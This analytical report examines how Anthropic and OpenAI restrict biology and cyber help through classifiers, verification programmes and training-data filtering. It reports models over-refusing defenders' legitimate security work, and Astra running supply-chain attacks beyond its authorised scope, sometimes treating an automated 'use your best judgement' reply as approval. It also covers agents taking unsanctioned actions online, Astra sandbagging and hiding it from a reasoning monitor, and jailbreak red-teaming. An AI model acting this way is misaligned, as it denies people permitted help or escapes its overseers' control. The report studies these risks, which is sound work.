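Customers would notice little difference between the two, and Anthropic could truthfully announce an 85% reduction in either case. Outsiders would need the rate of missed requests to tell them apart, and Anthropic did not give it. The phrase "generally trigger" allows for some misses.

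Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving, which makes the safety margin thinner. A disguised request that would have reached only harmless material in June might therefore reach some dual-use work after August. That depends on how much the classifier has improved, which the 85% figure does not measure.

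Biology blocks fell by a further 40% or so between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology about as often as the revised Fable 5, blocks in November were at roughly 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60).

### What professional researchers still can't use

After the revision, Fable 5 could help a doctor interpret a patient's results, but a weaker model still handled requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Drug developers have to design molecules and check whether they are toxic, so the restriction affects a central part of their work.

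Biologists are also the scientists Anthropic has done most to attract. Three weeks after the revision, it published *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), which offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists in general and reported that the company's earlier research credits had gone largely to people in the biological sciences. Anthropic told applicants to a separate programme on rare diseases that they could spend their credits on Opus or other models approved for biology. Projects likely to trigger the classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

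### Why Opus 5.5 has stricter rules than Opus 5

Anthropic also applies different biology safeguards to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but has similar safeguards, because Anthropic judges that it falls short of Fable 5 on long, practical research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

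| Model | Biology requests that go to another model | Model that answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | None | – |
| Opus 5.5 | Dual-use work, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 at launch | Most of biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 from August 2026 | Dual-use work, as for Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |

A toxicologist can therefore get an answer from Opus 5, then ask Opus 5.5 the same question and may have it passed back to Opus 5. Anthropic is rating what the stronger model could add, since the question itself is no more dangerous than before. This is consistent with measuring risk by uplift.

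A laboratory that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 will see new interruptions, although Opus 5 will still answer its flagged requests. Opus 5 is now in effect the strongest model available for dual-use biology without verification, even to users of Fable 5.2. Unless Anthropic narrows the classifiers again or moves the fallback to a stronger model, the gap between the models available to verified and unverified biologists will grow with each new release.

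### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research can get past that limit through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic says that verified members get its most capable models for internal research and development. These are versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work".

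In June, Anthropic had planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers. The later programme offers more permissive safeguards instead, which suggests that some classifiers keep running even for verified users. That would give Anthropic some protection if a member's account were stolen or misused.

Anthropic said in June that outside researchers would get access within weeks, but in August it was still promising to develop a route for them. IntuitionLabs, a company that writes about AI for the life sciences, describes the programme as invite-only after the release of Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access, with safeguards designed to support both cybersecurity and the life sciences. But verification in one field does not seem to cover the other. IntuitionLabs reports that Mythos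 5.1 keeps the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology that Anthropic had applied to Mythos 5, so a security firm with access to Mythos would still be blocked from using it for virology.

Unlike the lowest tier of the cyber programme, the life sciences programme is open only to organisations, according to the help page, so a biologist who works alone or whose employer won't apply has no obvious way to get access. The limit to internal research could also exclude a company that wants to build a biology product for its customers. Because Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, a drug company may also have to let Anthropic store details of molecules the company has not yet patented.

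Vetting institutions will not resolve every difficult case. The bird-flu researcher whom Anthropic investigated in May had credible institutional backing, and the chikungunya proposal looked like the work of civilian scientists until someone noticed where the research would take place. Reviewers would have caught little by checking that the applicants were real scientists, and would have had to ask what the applicants intended to do and judge whether it was worth the risk.

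### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for requests in biology and some other subjects even when its classifiers block them before the model produces any output. The company says its false-positive rates in these subjects were its lowest as of September 2026. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since attackers who pay for every failed attempt can afford fewer of them.

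The classifier has a low false-positive rate even though it keeps virologists from using the model. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's scope, and dual-use research is inside it. When a vaccine researcher's question goes to Opus 5, the classifier has worked as intended, however good the researcher's reasons were. The low rate is therefore a poor guide to how often honest professionals get blocked. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, though Anthropic still charges for the block.

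Blocked requests usually cost little. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a researcher who submits 100,000 tokens of papers and lab notes would pay $1 for a request that the classifier stops at once. The fallback model's answer is charged separately at that model's rates, though Anthropic credits part of the cost of processing the conversation again. An attacker who sends 1,000-token prompts would pay one cent per failure, or $100 for 10,000 failures. That might discourage a hobbyist, but it would hardly discourage the well-resourced groups that Anthropic gave as a reason for the broad block.

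## Security defenders refused by safeguards

A safeguard may block a security team's request while an intruder is still in the team's network. Earlier tests of how often models wrongly refuse security requests used invented prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) used real prompts from people whose systems were under attack.

### The Scale study

The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They analysed 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each consisted of one prompt and one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

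| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |

System hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into, so it is odd that models refused it most often.

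Campbell's (2026) summary for Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals. But the paper's definition of refusal also includes answers that deflected the question, for instance by recommending a professional, and answers too vague to act on. The share of outright refusals is therefore probably lower than 12.2%.

Even the looser figure may be too high. The researchers counted refusals with software that searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of malware could contain either phrase, so the 34.3% for malware analysis is especially doubtful. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software had counted 50%. If the software overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate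 would be about 8.5% (12.2 × 35/50). The researchers acknowledge that their rates are upper bounds.

Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. The study therefore shows that models refused requests from defenders, but not that the refusals weakened any team's defense.

### What carries over to classifiers

The study measured refusals that result from the models' own training. It did not test separate classifiers, and all three models date from 2024, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often the classifiers on Fable 5 block defenders. The reasons for the refusals are more likely to apply to those classifiers too.

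Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a prompt that contained at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload". That sounds as if they were reacting to a list of forbidden words, but the study's own numbers suggest otherwise. If a share *v* of the prompts contained such a word, then

0.305 × *v* + 0.112 × (1 − *v*) = 0.122

so *v* is about 5%, or roughly 120 prompts. Those prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so were responses to prompts with none of the words.

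Campbell and colleagues found better evidence of what triggered the refusals. They turned each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a small model to predict refusals from the embeddings. Given one refused and one answered prompt, it identified the refused one about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to have refused prompts similar in meaning to harmful requests.

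Safety classifiers also learn to recognise harmful text from labelled examples, and they can mistake a defender's question about an attack for an attacker's because the two are similar. But these mistakes should be easier to correct, because the developer can retrain the classifier separately from the model.

### Accounts from 2026

Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer and chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He tried Fable 5 when it came out in June. In CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026), he says that the system automatically sent his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, attack detection and basic forensics (reconstructing what an intruder did). CSO Online suggested that the classifiers might be detecting the topic of cybersecurity rather than separating harmless requests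 from malicious ones. One person's first tests can't establish whether this is so. But Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so at least some of these switches were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standard.

A month later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had the same problem after an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved. To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company does not name the models or say whether the refusals came from classifiers or from the models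 themselves.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken, and the credentials mentioned in the log never left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

*The Safety Penalty*, an August 2026 opinion piece by David J. Bianco of Cisco's threat research group, Talos, generalizes from the incident to a "safety penalty", his term for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public interrupt legitimate security work. He says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, although the company's account mentions no delay. He gives no refusal rates but advises security teams to start measuring their own. A later Cisco Talos newsletter, *Sorry, I can't help with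 that*, reports a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings, in which higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

Some defenders avoid the problem by not upgrading. SC Media quotes Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the guardrails on newer models "increasingly block legitimate analysis". He misses whatever the newer models do better, and a count of blocked requests would not include that loss.

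### Why saying "I'm authorised" helps so little

A classifier that sees only the text of a conversation cannot verify that a user is authorised to do security work. A penetration tester has a contract with the system's owner, and an incident responder works for the company that owns the logs, but an attacker can falsely claim either.

In the Scale study, claims of authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims and tried those prompts again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, since a model can answer differently on a second attempt. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, is much weaker evidence, because the published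 percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both.

Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may reinforce the model's classification of a request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers. They treat this as a failure to understand authorisation, but some distrust would be reasonable. In an invented example, 990 defenders and 10 attackers ask for the same help. One in five defenders claims to be authorised, compared with eight in ten attackers, who expect resistance. Someone who makes the claim is therefore more likely to be an attacker than someone who doesn't.

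- With a claim of authorisation: 198 defenders and 8 attackers, so 3.9% are attackers.
- Without one: 792 defenders and 2 attackers, so 0.25% are attackers.

A system trained on this traffic would correctly learn that the claim is a warning sign, even though 96% of the people who make it are honest. If the developer told the system to trust the claim instead, all ten attackers would soon make it.

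Campbell therefore wants developers to treat authorisation as a signal from the system rather than as text in a prompt. Verification programmes do roughly this by attaching permission to a vetted account. An attacker would find it much harder to obtain such an account than to claim authorisation in a prompt.

The problem may be worse for automated defenders. Developers often give an AI agent standing instructions that describe its role, and a line saying that it has permission to analyse threats might trigger refusals. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues, who did not test agents, warn that an agent might instead report that it had secured the system when it had not.

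### Do refusals help attackers?

*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the technology services company WWT, argues that refusals on hosted models stop few determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never had to get past a commercial model's safeguards. Other attackers can use open-weight models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, makes a similar case in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), though Forlini notes that his business depends on open models.

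The argument is strong for tasks that open models can do. GLM-5.2 could analyse the attack log, so blocking that analysis on a hosted model did not keep it from attackers. But defenders can download the same models, as Hugging Face did. The attacker's main advantage is being able to choose and test a model weeks in advance, while a defender may discover in the middle of an emergency that a hosted model refuses to help. Most security teams also lack Hugging Face's hardware and experience with open models, and some employers may not allow Chinese models.

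The argument is weaker for tasks that open models can't yet do, because blocking those tasks on a leading hosted model withholds help that attackers can't get from open models. WWT concedes that the Hugging Face attack showed how capable a leading model is with its refusals removed, and that this capability is why developers added them.

Many potential attackers are also less determined than WWT assumes. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) warns about people who can use AI to do harm without the long training that usually also teaches professional ethics. A refusal may stop some of them, particularly those who wouldn't know how to set up their own model. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* quotes Jeff Crume, who accepts that some developers will never add guardrails. He still thinks AI can give defenders an advantage by helping them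 find flaws first, which is a reason to avoid blocking that work.

Blocks may also reveal information, since CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* observed in October 2026 that a block can itself signal a vulnerability.

These accounts support the claim that safeguards have delayed defenders and kept them from using better models, which is narrower than the claim in WWT's post. None of them shows that an attack succeeded or did more damage because a model refused to help. Cisco Talos states that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own computers after companies banned them, but it cites no evidence. Nobody has counted the people who gave up after a refusal, so it is unknown whether they outnumber the hackers who switched models.

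### How much the remedies help

Falling back to another model addresses part of the complaint. Lee still got answers from Opus 4.8, so he lost only the stronger model's advantage over it. An automated investigation could also continue with a weaker model instead of stopping, but only if that model's safeguards accept the material. Bianco suggests a different fallback, in which a security team's software detects refusals and sends those requests to a less restricted model that the team controls. The team then has to maintain a second system and make sure that both models interpret a request the same way.

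Verification suits planned work better than emergencies. Even the two-day target for the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is slow compared with the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents spread through several internal systems in one weekend. A team that applies after discovering an intruder may be too late, so it needs approval in advance.

Narrower categories should reduce the number of blocks, which has already fallen on Fable 5.2. However, a better definition of incident response won't help if the classifier fails to recognise such work in a log full of attack commands. Training the classifier on more real investigations labelled as harmless might help.

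Excluding cybersecurity data from training would avoid this type of block but could leave defenders with a less useful model. A model that had learned little about attacks might accept Hugging Face's log and then misinterpret it.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns them not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Following Hugging Face's advice requires an open-weight model that can analyze attacks. If more developers remove cyber material from such models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the models may become less useful both to attackers and to defenders who keep them as a backup.

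## OpenAI: filtered biology data, and classifiers with access tiers for cybersecurity

OpenAI uses both methods. It has removed texts about weapons from the training data of some models, and it uses classifiers with the models it hosts. Its documents describe classifiers for both biology and cybersecurity, but data exclusion only for biology and other weapons subjects.

### What OpenAI removed from training

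OpenAI has documented data removal most clearly for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with the filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card describes no equivalent filter for texts about hacking. OpenAI also used only about half of several other biology-related datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its study of how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss. Halving a dataset is cruder than filtering it because halving also removes harmless biology.

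Less information is available about OpenAI's newest hosted models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, names only one filtering target, personal information, but doesn't say there were no others. OpenAI also credits changes in the pretraining data with improving the model's *alignment* (how reliably it acts as people intend), but that is a separate goal from keeping dangerous knowledge out.

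Even if OpenAI filtered biology texts for Astra, the model still learned a great deal of virology. It scored 55.8% on 322 questions about laboratory problems, while virology experts averaged 22.1% on such questions.

### What malicious fine-tuning achieved

OpenAI can't enforce a classifier around gpt-oss, so before the release its researchers tried to do what an attacker might. They used *malicious fine-tuning*, a form of adversarial fine-tuning meant to make a model as dangerous as possible. They trained the larger gpt-oss model on tasks related to biological threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges.

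OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, its policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the framework's High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human involvement. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. It also scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below High in both.

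This supports OpenAI's decision to release the model, but it is weak evidence that the filter worked. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have had to put an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss through the same training. The model also stayed below High in cybersecurity, where OpenAI reported no removal of hacking texts, so gpt-oss may not have been capable enough to reach High in either field. It could also browse the web and look up some of what the filter had removed. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments are a better test of whether a filter withstands fine-tuning because they compared filtered and unfiltered models.

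### Biology classifiers on hosted models

OpenAI had biology safeguards before it thought its models needed equally strict ones for cybersecurity. In September 2025, it gave GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, the biology safeguards it had developed for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. It rated the model High in biology but below High in cybersecurity.

Astra is also High in biology, and a single system now monitors both subjects in two steps:

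1. A fast classifier scans every conversation and picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.
2. A slower model reasons about that content, decides which category of threat it belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the main model's activations, much like Anthropic's probes. If these detect signs of a harmful answer, the system stops displaying it while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so a false positive at this stage briefly delays the answer.

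OpenAI also trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests. It keeps this training separate from the classifiers' training so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, the model and a classifier each stop 95% of harmful requests. Only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 5% do if they miss exactly the same requests.

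SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, tested the safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. At these rates, Astra would correctly refuse 167 more of every 1,000 harmful requests than Sol, but would mistakenly refuse 37 more of every 1,000 harmless ones (47 instead of 10). Real users send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so in practice the additional mistakes would greatly outnumber the additional correct refusals.

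Astra did not refuse 17% of the requests, but some of its answers to them may not have been dangerous. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in risk.

OpenAI blocks some dual-use laboratory help for the general public, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted institutions can get more of this help through Trusted Access for Biology Research, which resembles Anthropic's life sciences programme. OpenAI gives these institutions higher-risk answers from its main models, which suggests that it has left a good deal of dual-use biology knowledge in them.

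### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI extended the same pattern of safeguards plus vetted access to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. It announced a pilot of vetted access the same day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

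At that stage OpenAI rerouted some suspicious-looking requests to GPT-5.2, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*. The company expected this to affect very little traffic. In March it extended the cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. OpenAI added the activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

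- Without human help, it can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI's strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from tests on widely used software, in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop an exploit for a browser build that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In tests by an outside firm, Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the rating depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests.

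The higher rating required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. Without any classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned its training examples.

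Four private red-teaming organisations then tested the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Much of this internal testing used the model's reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which ordinary attackers can't see. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist.

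### Who gets fewer restrictions

For most users, OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of exploits that combine several flaws. When OpenAI's monitoring marks an account as higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally allow, and the monitoring looks at more context. These stricter measures partly counter attackers who split a project into harmless-looking steps, though someone who spreads the steps over several accounts might avoid being marked.

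OpenAI gives vetted defenders more help through its Daybreak programme. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* reports that the programme launched in May 2026 with three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work. ITPro reports that OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers in August, one of which is Daybreak Blue.

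Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes an even smaller group at first, limited to selected testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Access through Daybreak Blue was to follow. Organisations can apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity, but they must turn on additional account security, presumably because stolen trusted identities are among the threats OpenAI plans for.

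OpenAI measured how much difference Daybreak Blue makes:

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw matters | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking systems to test them | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra completes 38 times as many of the exploit tasks for a Daybreak Blue user as for an ordinary one. Excluding training data could not produce such a difference within a single model. Some restrictions remain even in Daybreak Blue. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

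OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause ordinary customers more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. OpenAI warned that they might interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks, and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### What Astra can do with the classifiers off

Testers who want to measure Astra's own skills turn the classifiers off.

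The most demanding published test is UK AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its predecessor, the original Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and used $168 worth of computing.

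Real networks may be harder to attack than Zero Energy. Nobody was defending it while the models worked, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, and AISI switched off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons.

The way the models succeeded is a problem for data exclusion. Given only a goal, they worked out new techniques through experiments and built their own tools. In OpenAI's tests, too, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which no training text could have described. But neither test measured how much Astra relied on security texts, so removing them from its training data might still have made it slower or less reliable.

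### Attacks that nobody requested

The testers in Zero Energy told the models to attack, but UK AISI has also studied whether models carry out attacks that nobody asked for. In September 2026 it published a test of a pre-release version of Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off, which Help Net Security describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model was supposed to carry out a security test within set limits on a simulated internet. In 29.2% of runs it completed a *supply-chain attack* on software outside those limits, tampering with other software that the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

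AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

The 29.2% figure reflects both willingness and skill, because a run counts only if the model attempts an attack and succeeds. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in 97% of its attempts and the other in 21%, their completion rates would be about 29% and 6%, close to the published figures. Part of the increase may therefore come from Astra being better at completing attacks, but skill can't be the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the others.

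OpenAI's own tests, however, suggest the opposite. The company built a simulation, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In another simulation, which used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

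Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another. OpenAI knew which failure it was looking for when it built its Hugging Face test, and it later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. AISI's test has a different weakness, which is that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was simulated and changed its behavior in response.

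That objection doesn't apply to an accident at AISI in July, when the agents were on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a routine evaluation. Of the 19 actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm from them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, so the programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising". AISI admitted that its setup had partly enabled the behaviour but was surprised by how proactive the agents had been, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The runs show what these models may do with an open connection and no classifiers, but they can't be used to estimate how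 often this happens to ordinary customers. The setup was closer to normal use for Mythos 5, which Anthropic provides to vetted defenders without its cyber safeguards.

### Misuse and unrequested action

Classifiers designed to stop people from misusing a model may also stop some attacks that the model starts by itself, since the commands can look the same in both cases. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block what Astra did in the simulation. OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack that agents in an internal evaluation carried out on Hugging Face.

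The protection is weakest where the classifiers have to permit attacks. A penetration tester with Daybreak Blue may have permission to attack one company's systems. If the tester's agent goes on to attack a supplier's network on its own, its commands may be the same as those OpenAI has just allowed. A classifier that only recognises dangerous techniques would miss this, because only the target is wrong. Other unrequested acts, such as deleting a customer's files, may not resemble hacking.

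OpenAI therefore runs a second system on Astra, which it calls misalignment monitoring. The monitor compares the agent's actions and written reasoning with the user's instructions, and it can pause or end the conversation if it finds a serious discrepancy. It runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some work that customers run through OpenAI's API, because it can't link the separate requests.

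A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model reasoning honestly. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not reported that Astra hides its intentions without being told to, and Astra could not hide long calculations from a monitor that saw all its work. Still, the company concluded that models of this class could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions.

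Developers can restrict what an agent can reach without having to recognise its intentions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after the July runs, AISI began building network controls that limit when agents can use the internet, and monitoring that should block malicious activity as it happens. OpenAI has also isolated its own research systems more tightly. AISI warns that such barriers could also become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

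## The Deep Ignorance experiments: removing biothreat knowledge before training

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtered and unfiltered models, a comparison OpenAI did not report for gpt-oss. Researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several versions of one model from scratch, one on the full data and the others on data without most texts related to biological threats. They published their results in August 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. The project's pretraining runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why so few groups outside large companies had tried this.

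### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The researchers could not responsibly publish test questions about making biological weapons, or a collection of texts that would help someone answer them, so they worked with *proxy* knowledge, which is harmless in itself but closely related to the dangerous kind. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. One question asks which kind of viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. WMDP-Bio also comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the researchers examples of what the filter should remove and what it should keep.

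The exam is flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, then dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868.

Deep Ignorance also uses a harder version of the multiple-choice test, in which the model never sees the four options together. The model assigns each answer a probability as a continuation of the question, and the most probable answer counts as its choice. This makes it harder to succeed by ruling out options that look wrong.

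### How the filter works

The full filter has two stages, a word list and a trained classifier:

1. A language model extracted specialised terms from the proxy papers and then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178.
2. A program searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two passed straight into the training data. This was about 92% of the main collection.
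3. A small classifier scored the rest for proxy knowledge.
4. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold and kept the others.

This is a cascade like Anthropic's, with a first stage so simple that it runs on ordinary processors.

A web page about a virus may read nothing like a scientific paper on it, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams to give the classifier varied examples. They set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a slight resemblance to proxy knowledge was enough to remove a document. This low threshold works like the safety margin of a live classifier. It removed 5% of the documents in the final training phase, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

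Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. Generating the classifier's training examples took about half of that, and this amount need not increase for a larger model. The least compute-intensive of Anthropic's weapons classifiers have a similarly small overhead, so computing requirements give a developer little reason to prefer either method.

The filter flagged many documents it should have kept. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. That share would probably be lower in ordinary web text, where such documents are rarer. The researchers did not measure accuracy on the real training data, but they published samples of what they removed. Even with a classifier as a second check, the filter removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament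 cut short by COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture that included many scientific papers. The researchers made up for removed documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

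They concentrated on two filtered models. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, which let them keep nearly half of the flagged documents.

| Test (% correct) | Random guessing | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
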